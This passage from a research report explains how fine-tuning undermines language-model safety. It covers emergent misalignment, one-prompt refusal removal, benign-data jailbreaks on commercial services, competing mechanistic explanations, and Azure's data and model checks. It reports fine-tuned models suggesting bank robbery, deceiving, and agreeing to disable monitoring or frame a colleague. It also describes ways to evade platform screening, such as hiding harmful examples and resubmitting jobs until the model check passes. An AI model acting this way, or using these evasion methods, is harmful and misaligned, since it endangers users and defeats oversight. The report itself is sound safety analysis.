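OpenAI researchers reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct ones. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish.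 When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained on bad car advice gave robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as its first three ideas.

The OpenAI team also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of refusals cannot fully explain the misalignment. Reinforcement fine-tuning also caused misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded inaccurate answers. This is relevant to reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, although the grader in the experiment rewarded errors by design.

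To test how much bad data causes misalignment, the team mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75 per cent.

In later experiments, models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers at rates similar to or higher than those Betley and colleagues found with code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical or sports advice gave misaligned answers to about 27 per cent of questions from other fields, and a model trained on bad financial advice did so 34.5 per cent of the time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of 17 to 35 per cent across several models and fields, and hardly any misaligned answers after training on good advice.

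Training data need not be wrong to make a model misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained models on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. On Betley's eight questions, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences (5.9 per cent), and 47 of 1,039 after training on the scatological ones (4.5 per cent). Another team had found 4 per cent after training on insecure code. A check for harmful content would be unlikely to reject the aesthetic data.

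### Which models are affected

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with more than a million answers. They trained GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models on secure and on insecure code, and counted a model as affected only if the insecure version behaved significantly worse than the secure one. GPT-4o was clearly affected, most strongly on a test of deception, where the gap was 23 percentage points. Three open-weight models were affected in one of two training runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

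The open-weight models on Bedrock's and Foundry's managed lists have at most 70 billion weights, so this looks reassuring. But insecure code seems to be a weak trigger for smaller models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, it had worked only on versions specialised for programming. (Schreiber and Goldstein's Llama-3.1-70B, affected in one run of two, is a partial exception.)

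Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used a wider range of data. They trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items, leaving out any on the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets.

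| Base model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, deception only | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 |

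Llama 3.3 70B, which Foundry customers can fine-tune, had the second-largest shift. Domingues and colleagues see no clear relationship between model size and the shift, though they tested nothing above 70 billion weights and so cannot rule out a threshold higher up. Schreiber and Goldstein found a link with size after training on code and an even stronger one after medical training, so the two papers partly disagree.

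Refusals changed much less than other behaviour. After training, Gemma-3-4B refused slightly more often but deceived much more. A platform that only counted refusals might have recorded an improvement. The increases in deception are smaller than the figures suggest, because the base models already failed that test 46 to 70 per cent of the time. For a model that starts at a 60 per cent failure rate, a shift of 0.425 means a rise to 77 per cent.

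Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance. Ministral lost nearly seven points on ordinary ability tests, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8-27B may appear immune because of the training method. LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, because the other 48 have a different design.

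The amount of training also matters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, models had learned on average 93 per cent of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. But the researchers made only one pass through the data and saved a checkpoint every five steps. Foundry saves one after each full pass, so a customer there could easily miss the point before misalignment appears.

### Competing explanations

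Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that fine-tuning causes misalignment by strengthening a character the model already contains. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, about 2.1 million in this case. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad data and adjusted them one at a time. For ten of these, turning the feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned fine-tuned versions behave better. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona".

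The loss in supervised fine-tuning falls with any change that makes the wrong answers more probable, which suggests why training would strengthen such a feature. One such change is to become more like a character who gives bad advice about everything, and this is perhaps easier than learning a separate set of errors about cars. The model then takes on the character's other habits too. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, which also fits the idea that training had shifted a balance between existing characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona from the model before any fine-tuning, so the persona could be a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of the result.

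Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, think that training mainly destabilises the model's good character and does not install a coherent bad one. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave widely varying answers and often failed to name their real developer. A model that had taken on a single villainous character would presumably be more consistent. Training two open-weight models to confuse their own writing with another model's also made the misalignment worse. These results are decent evidence that identity plays some part, but the two explanations may be compatible, because a model with no stable idea of its own name could still have an active toxic persona.

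Giordani argues that narrow training erodes the alignment a model already has. OpenAI's result with the model that had no safety training counts against the simplest form of this view, although that model also behaved well on most questions to begin with. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* suggests a link to refusals. In misaligned models, features connected with refusing and responding to a crisis became weaker, while those connected with sarcasm and manipulation became stronger. Domingues and colleagues observe that the supporters of each explanation used different data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

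### One prompt and 44 categories of harm

In February 2026 a Microsoft team showed that refusals can collapse across the board after training on a single prompt. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, used reinforcement fine-tuning on one request, for a fake news article that could cause panic. Microsoft describes the prompt as relatively mild, since it mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. It was enough to weaken refusals in all 15 open-weight models that the team tested, which have between 7 and 20 billion weights:

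- gpt-oss-20b
- three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B)
- Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B
- Llama 3.1 8B
- Ministral 3 8B and 14B, each in an instruction-following and a reasoning version
- Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, and Qwen 3 8B and 14B

The paper gives the most detail for gpt-oss-20b. The model's attack success rate rose from 13 to 93 per cent on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, and it rose in nearly all of them. On StrongREJECT, another test set, it rose from zero to 46 per cent, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the test. The model's ordinary abilities hardly changed.

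The researchers set out to remove the safeguards, fully controlled the training, and had no platform checking their work. Their experiment shows that someone who intends to do damage can spread it widely with very little data. It is little evidence of how often this happens by accident, and it doesn't mean that one stray prompt in the bank's file would ruin its assistant. The result matters for Bedrock, where customers can still use reinforcement fine-tuning on gpt-oss-20b. Limiting the number of harmful prompts in a file would give little protection there.

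Microsoft says that alignment still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments, but can be more fragile than teams assume once they adapt a model. It advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual capability tests.

### Results on commercial services

Researchers ran most of the open-weight experiments on machines they controlled. On a commercial service, the company can inspect the data, test the fine-tuned model and filter its answers. Fraser and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini slightly safer after fine-tuning on OpenAI's service in 2025, as described above, but others have had worse results.

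*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57 per cent of test requests and Claude 3 Haiku on AWS did so for 72 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the original Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a bug bounty for reporting the problem. AWS later retired Claude 3 Haiku as part of the model's normal life cycle. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) finds that harmless-looking preference data, in a format that commercial services support, can also make models comply with more harmful requests.

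In June 2026, Tagade and colleagues reported an experiment closer to what a customer might do without bad intent. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences through OpenAI's public service, using the default settings and a single pass through the data. The model's misalignment score rose from 0.03 to 0.49. The score averages four measures: false answers on a test of truthfulness, misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, and willingness to disable monitoring or frame a colleague in two invented scenarios. GPT-4.1 is still open to existing customers on Foundry, but Microsoft runs its own checks there, so the result might be different.

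OpenAI's safety test rejected every GPT-4.1 derivative that Tagade and colleagues had also trained to confuse its own writing with another model's. They take this as a sign of severe misalignment, which is plausible, but the rejection also prevented them from measuring it. OpenAI had let them use the derivatives that scored 0.49, so its test evidently caught some kinds of bad behaviour and missed others.

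### Malicious, careless and lawful customers

A platform that finds harmful or faulty text in a training file still has to work out why it is there. A malicious customer wants a model that helps with requests the base model refuses. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) points out that such a customer can mix a small share of harmful examples into ordinary data, where they are hard to recognise. OpenAI's researchers add that merely incorrect data might serve the same purpose and look innocent.

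A careless customer can upload similar data by mistake. Suppose the bank exports 6,000 answers from old customer chats, and 1,500 of them describe rules that have since changed. That is 25%, the proportion at which wrong health advice began to misalign GPT-4o. The bank's errors may do less damage, because its answers were correct when written, whereas those in OpenAI's experiment were deliberately wrong. The experiment with educational code suggests that such context matters, but none of these experiments tested honest errors directly.

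Proofreading the training data would not catch every problem. A customer might have another model write the training answers to save money. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes research in which models picked up violent tendencies from such data even though it contained no reference to violence. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found in small models that bad examples with little effect on their own could cause hidden misbehaviour when mixed with clean ones.

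Some customers have a lawful need for harmful text. A company that trains a moderation classifier, for example, has to include the threats and scams it should detect. Fraser and colleagues used a model of this kind as their judge. Its developers had trained it on 2,640 unsafe requests with a model's responses, each labelled by hand as fulfilling or refusing the request. A keyword search would flag nearly every line of such a file. But the harmful text is all in the input, and supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model only on the answers, which here are just labels. A platform could therefore learn something by checking whether harmful text appears in the inputs or the answers. The classifier might still lose its own refusals, but if it only outputs labels, it has little opportunity to give dangerous advice.

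Honest customers can also trigger a platform's safeguards when they test a fine-tuned model. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because ten test questions asked the model to promote political beliefs. They could not resolve the matter before their deadline, so they finished the study without those questions.

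The hardest lawful case is a customer who wants fewer refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to avoid excessive refusals. The ministry's training file might look much like a malicious customer's, with harmful requests and helpful answers, and its fine-tuned model would fail the same refusal test. To tell the two customers apart, the platform would need to know who the customer is and who will have access to the model.

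## Studies of why refusals give way

If a bank knew why its harmless examples had weakened a model's refusals, it could choose safer examples, and the platform would know what to test for. Researchers have offered four main explanations. First, safety training may affect little more than the opening words of an answer, so small changes undo it. Second, harmless examples may move the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. Third, the model may still detect that a request is harmful but no longer refuse it. Fourth, the model may lose what it learned in safety training, as it can lose any skill that the new training doesn't exercise. These explanations overlap, and much of the evidence fits more than one.

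### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, it began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When they forced each of its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. The model had evidently learned from ordinary text how a passage that opens with a refusal continues, so safety training only needs to make that opening likely. Little in the training pushes the model to learn more than this, because the training material hardly ever includes an answer that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

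When the team instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued with harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time.

If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should change the opening most, and protecting the opening should protect the refusals. Both predictions held for Llama 2. In a run on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens changed far more than later ones, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six updates. The team then tried a loss function that held mainly the first five tokens close to their original probabilities. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 23.4 per cent with the ordinary loss and 3.2 per cent with the modified one, and the summaries were nearly as good. (Gemma, the other model in the experiment, barely lost any refusals on harmless data, so it offered little to protect.)

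Safety training need not be this shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text nearly three times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. Shallowness explains why refusals are easy to undo, but not why fine-tuning on recipes and trivia would undo them.

### When a harmless example pulls against refusals

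A short derivation shows how a training step on one subject can affect behaviour on another. Let θ stand for the model's weights and L_s for the safety loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to refusing a harmful request. Let g_s be the gradient of that loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, and g_c the gradient of the loss on the customer's examples. One training step with learning rate η moves the weights to θ′ = θ − ηg_c. For a small step, the first-order expansion is

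L_s(θ′) ≈ L_s(θ) + g_s · (θ′ − θ) = L_s(θ) − η (g_s · g_c).

The inner product g_s · g_c comes from multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. The customer's training step makes refusals more likely if this product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take a model with only two weights, a learning rate of 0.1, g_s = (2, 1) and a refusal probability of 0.80. Three customers upload different files:

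| Customer's gradient g_c | Inner product with g_s | Change in safety loss | Refusal probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | −0.1 | 0.88 |
| (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| (1, −3) | 2 − 3 = −1 | +0.1 | 0.72 |

Training on any of the three files moves the first weight in the direction that helps refusals and the second in the direction that hurts them. The files differ only in the balance between these two effects, which nobody could see by reading the examples.

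He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to search Alpaca and Dolly for harmless examples that weaken a model's safeguards. They computed a gradient for each example from the first ten tokens of its answer. They scored the example by that gradient's similarity to the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average gradient of refusals to the same ten requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 66.5 per cent after training on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, 13.0 per cent after 100 random ones and 3.8 per cent after the 100 lowest-scoring. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave a similar rate to the highest-scoring set, 65.8 per cent.

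A second method compared the model's internal representations of the examples instead of their gradients. It reached 71.0 per cent on Alpaca but 31.8 per cent on Dolly, where the gradient method reached 53.3 per cent. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions. This makes some sense if the opening of a response matters most, since instructions for a crime also tend to start with a numbered step.

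The score worked only when it included the refusals. When the team ranked examples by similarity to harmful answers alone, the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did slightly more damage than the highest-scoring (53.1 against 46.6 per cent). On Dolly, the lowest-scoring examples did far more damage (47.9 against 4.9 per cent). He and colleagues suspect some confounding factor. Harmful answers and refusals to the same questions may share features such as topic, which subtracting the similarity to refusals would remove.

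The expansion is also limited because it describes only one small step. If safety training has brought L_s close to its minimum, g_s is close to zero and the inner product predicts almost nothing. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from that situation, in which the safety loss grows with the square of the distance that the weights move in a few sensitive directions. The customer's gradient may avoid those directions at first and turn towards them later. Suppose that only the first weight is sensitive and that training begins by moving only the second. If the push on the first weight grows in proportion to how far the second has moved, then over training time t the first weight moves in proportion to t² and the safety loss rises in proportion to t⁴. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the rise in safety loss by sixteen, which would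 look like a sudden collapse.

The theorem holds only under stated conditions and early in training. Springer and colleagues could not measure how strongly the gradient turns in a real model because that required too much computation. When they trained all the weights, a simpler score based on how far training had moved the weights in sensitive directions separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. The score did not work reliably for LoRA, the method Microsoft uses on Foundry.

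### The routing study

In September 2026 Guo and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognize harm intact but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the standard release and two with further safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They then trained each version on harmless Alpaca examples for five passes through the data. With 100 examples in batches of 20, this takes only 25 updates. They tested the models on the same 330 harmful requests as the Llama 2 experiments, used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and averaged the results over two runs.

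| Safety training | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard release | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 further examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 further examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 further examples looked perfectly safe before fine-tuning but ended up worse than the standard release. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, with rates between 63.6 and 72.4 per cent after 100 examples. A Llama model trained to refuse through DPO went from zero to 67 per cent.

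Other learned skills declined much less. Guo and colleagues taught separate copies of the models to answer science questions and then gave them the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy fell from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent for Llama and from 96.1 to 91.4 per cent for Qwen. Scores for recalling news stories fell from 46.2 to 39.8 for Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 for Qwen.

But the Llama runs also did a fair amount of damage to general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the standard release fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the model lost nearly a third of its lead over guessing. The Qwen results are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. Qwen's standard release lost less than five points on MMLU, while its attack success rate rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent.

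To locate the fault, the team first used a measure based on Fisher information to test how strongly the probability of a refusal reacts to small changes in each block of weights. In the Llama version with 10,000 further examples, fine-tuning made most middle layers less sensitive, but the peak sensitivity of one matrix in the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for science answers. This rise may partly be a symptom of weakened refusals rather than their cause, because the measure uses the gradients of refusals, which tend to grow when refusals become unlikely.

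The team next used a logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into a score for each possible next word, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

The researchers then copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, just before the first word of the answer. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9 per cent of the lead that refusal words had originally held over compliant ones. Copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model favour compliance. A high figure is to be expected for the last layer, because almost nothing happens between that layer and the choice of a word, so copying its state comes close to copying the answer. Copying earlier layers restored less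 of the lead. This result is more informative, because it suggests that later computation does part of the damage.

Ten examples of refusals were also enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after the 100-example runs. Even without retraining, forcing answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with 10,000 further examples. Guo and colleagues reason that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so the knowledge must have survived. But a forced apology had nearly the same effect on a Llama 2 that had never had safety training, so this test cannot show that anything from safety training survived. The ten-example repair is stronger evidence, and it would be stronger still if a model without safety training needed many more examples to reach zero.

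Guo and colleagues also tested the gradient explanation. They trained on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples, and the attack success rate still reached 53 to 55 per cent, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for random examples. They conclude that conflicting gradients make the damage worse but are not necessary for it. However, they appear to have ranked examples only against harmful ones, a method that failed for He and colleagues. A second ranking method, from *Benign Samples Matter!*, gave 62 to 71 per cent. The choice of model may matter more than the choice of examples. Training on 100 random Alpaca examples with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes gave a rate of 13 per cent in Llama 2 and about 76 per cent in Llama 3.1, though the tests and judges also differed.

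### Whether the model still recognises harm

The routing explanation predicts that a derivative that no longer refuses can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 derivatives of eight models with 8 to 32 billion weights. For each base model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to label a request harmful or harmless. They applied the probe unchanged to that model's derivatives, once at the last token of the request and once at the last token before the answer begins.

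At the end of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every derivative, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. In derivatives with clearly weakened refusals, the typical separation between the two kinds of request was 38 per cent of its original size, compared with 87 per cent in the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had drifted furthest. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for bank robbery instructions with a plan that began "Plan the heist", but after training on school maths it still refused.

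Fine-tuning disturbs this last position in any case. A probe for the length of the request also got worse there, but its decline followed the loss of refusals much less closely. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the probes were less accurate and kept 84 per cent of the original separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the compliance.

Experiments on models before any fine-tuning give some causal support. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, shifting a model's internal state in one direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting it in another tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal of harm gets stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, so the signal can be present while the model writes the answer.

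*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a model that could not forget what it had learned, because its weights were kept fixed. The researchers used harmless tasks to train only a link that fed it internal states from another model. The probability that its first token would begin a refusal still fell from 0.82 to 0.29. When the researchers forced its responses to begin with a five-token refusal, its compliance score fell from 31.1 per cent to zero. A model can therefore stop refusing without losing anything it has learned, although ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights and could also make it forget.

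### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as the first task a model learns and the customer's task as the second. Methods designed to prevent forgetting kept attack success rates lower than ordinary fine-tuning did. One of these methods corrects the training step when the inner product derived above is negative. The order of training also seems to matter. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. Forgetting would produce both results, but rehearsing refusals would also help to keep a route to refusal open.

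In the routing study, refusals collapsed quickly. The damage after 100 examples was about as bad as after 5,000, and ten examples repaired it. If this were ordinary forgetting, the loss should grow with the amount of training, other skills should fade at a similar pace, and relearning should take real effort. The quick collapse fits none of these patterns well. Longer training looks more like forgetting. With LoRA, attack success rates rose steadily as the data grew. Training all the weights on 5,000 examples cut the standard Llama's MMLU score to 28 per cent, barely above guessing. Guo and colleagues describe this larger decline as consistent with catastrophic forgetting.

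The probe results suggest that models don't forget what harm is. But models without safety training can already distinguish harmful requests internally, so that ability probably isn't the main thing safety training adds. Safety training teaches models to act on the distinction. Forgetting to do so and no longer connecting recognition to refusal may be the same change.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

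The studies largely agree that the damage appears in the model's last internal state before the answer and in the first few words of the answer. They disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data causes changes there, and about whether refusals are more fragile than other learned behaviors.

Repeating the gradient ranking on Llama 3.1, with both harmful answers and refusals as references, would be a fair test of the similarity explanation. If fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring examples left refusals intact, similarity would explain most of the damage. If the attack success rate still passed 50 per cent, some more general effect of training would have to be involved.

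In another experiment, researchers could train a model in an unrelated habit about as simple as refusing, such as opening every answer about cooking with a fixed sentence, and then fine-tune it on Alpaca. If the cooking sentence disappeared as quickly as the refusals, the loss of refusals wouldn't need an explanation specific to safety. The comparison with science questions can't settle this, because a model's knowledge of science comes mostly from its original training and is much more firmly established.

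The most useful test of the routing explanation would be to try to restore refusals using the signal that survives at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues leave this test to future work. If it worked in models that had stopped refusing, it would show that the surviving signal can still drive behaviour.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

The experiments behind all four explanations mostly used supervised fine-tuning. The derivation also applies to reinforcement fine-tuning, because it depends only on the direction of the training step. In reinforcement fine-tuning, that direction comes from the model's own answers, weighted by their scores, which may make the method less damaging to refusals. Fraser and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own answers hardly weakened refusals, and Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this kind of reinforcement learning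 causes less forgetting in general.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement training that rewarded correct answers in maths or coding. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, while in two models with supervised training it rose by 24.8 points. Other teams had trained those two models on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. Most of the team behind the paper work at AWS, which sells reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock.

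The average also hides some increases in harmful answers, because it includes models specialised in maths that began with very high rates and improved. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is a general assistant and so closer to what a customer would start from. On the largest test set, of 1,000 requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9 per cent before reinforcement training to 15.7 per cent afterwards, an increase too large to put down to chance. Reinforcement training still did much less damage than supervised training, after which two versions of the same model reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent.

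Cho and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement training leaves average safety unchanged if an answer's chance of earning the reward is statistically independent of its safety. That independence is a reasonable assumption for school maths, but it fails if the bank's grader penalises refusals. Microsoft's one-prompt experiment showed how far the effects of a reward that works against safety can spread. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The model learned to answer them, even though the same training penalised it for complying when the requests were in plain language.

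## What Microsoft and Amazon say they check

Microsoft says it screens a customer's training data before fine-tuning starts and tests the fine-tuned model before anyone can deploy it. It describes both steps in some detail for OpenAI models but hardly at all for open-weight ones. Amazon covers fine-tuning of partner models on Bedrock in two sentences, saying that some testing happens but not how much. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the wording changes over time, so the date of each version matters.

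### Azure's data check

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in its November 2025 version, gives the fullest account. When the bank submits its file, Azure screens the text for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the bank receives a message naming the categories. The bank pays nothing for the failed job and can correct the file and try again.

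None of the four categories covers fraud or bad advice. A file used to train the assistant to write convincing scam letters might contain no violent, sexual or hateful language. Such language may also be absent from most of the wrong answers on finance and car maintenance that made GPT-4o misaligned in OpenAI's experiments.

The data check can also stop lawful work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes an organisation that needed violent examples to train a classifier ("RAI" stands for responsible AI). It already had approval to change the content filters on its deployed models, but Azure still rejected its file for violence and reported a count of 70, probably of flagged lines. The rejected file was the validation file, which measures progress and does not normally change the model's weights, so Azure evidently screens validation files as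 well as training files.

The rejection follows from Microsoft's stated rule that customers cannot change the thresholds of the data check or the model check, and that their own content filter settings do not affect either one. Customers can, however, configure all of the content filter's categories, according to Microsoft's *default safety policies*, although Ayala's case suggests that some changes need approval.

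Customers may find it hard to predict whether a training file will pass. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports that Azure rejected a GPT-4o training file for violence although OpenAI's public moderation tool had not flagged it, even with the threshold at 0.001. This suggests that passing the public tool doesn't guarantee passing Azure's check, though it doesn't show that Azure was wrong.

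### Azure's model check

After training, Azure simulates conversations with the derivative and checks its answers for the same four kinds of content. Microsoft says it tests base models the same way. If the derivative produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, the bank cannot deploy it. The bank again learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing for the training run.

Microsoft does not explain how it generates the conversations. The check probably resembles a tool that Foundry customers can run on their own applications, because Microsoft says the check uses Azure's built-in risk and safety metrics. According to Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note*, the customer tool uses a specially trained GPT-4o model to send adversarial prompts to the application and another GPT-4o model to label the risk in each answer from very low to high.

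Whatever the details, the rule has a simple form. If N is the number of simulated conversations and h_c the number with harmful content in category c, then Azure blocks the derivative when

h_c / N > t_c

for at least one category, where t_c is the acceptable rate. Microsoft gives no value for N or t_c, and both matter a good deal.

In an invented example, Azure runs 100 conversations and tolerates violent answers in up to 5 per cent of them. A derivative with a true rate of 4 per cent should pass, but it would give six or more violent answers, and so fail, in 21 per cent of tests. A derivative with a true rate of 7 per cent should fail, but it would pass 29 per cent of the time. If the customer submitted the same job up to three times, the chance of at least one pass would be 64 per cent, provided that each run produced an equally harmful derivative and Azure drew new conversations each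 time. Azure would not charge for the failed runs. Running more conversations per test would reduce both kinds of error.

A fixed limit is also a poor measure of how much fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. If the base model's rate had been 1 per cent, a derivative at 4 per cent would still pass, even though the rate had quadrupled. By the standards of the experiments in earlier sections, that would be a clear loss of safety.

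Microsoft tests each customer's fine-tuned model in a private workspace in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. It does not store the training data for these tests, and the only result it stores is whether the model is deployable. Banks have good reasons to want this confidentiality, but it also means that a bank whose model passes receives no score and cannot tell whether this month's version came closer to the limit than last month's.

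Microsoft may check for more than the four categories it publishes. An October 2026 copy of its troubleshooting guide for AI coding agents lists a content safety block at deployment, caused by training data dense in personal information. The suggested fix is to remove the document types responsible. Either the model check covers more than Microsoft's main account describes, or personal details set off false alarms. Old customer chats are full of such details, so the bank could be blocked without having uploaded anything harmful.

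### Which Azure jobs the checks cover

The November 2025 account lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, not GPT-4.1-mini, the model the bank chose. By April 2026 Microsoft had moved the account to the documentation for the older "classic" version of Foundry, as shown by an index called *microsoft-foundry-classic*.

The GPT-4.1 family very probably goes through the model check too, though the evidence is indirect. According to the May 2026 version of Microsoft's fine-tuning guide, which covers these models, a customer can pause a running job, and Foundry then creates a deployable checkpoint once safety evaluations are complete. Pausing is available only for OpenAI models. Microsoft is unlikely to have dropped the data check for the GPT-4.1 family, but the guide doesn't confirm this.

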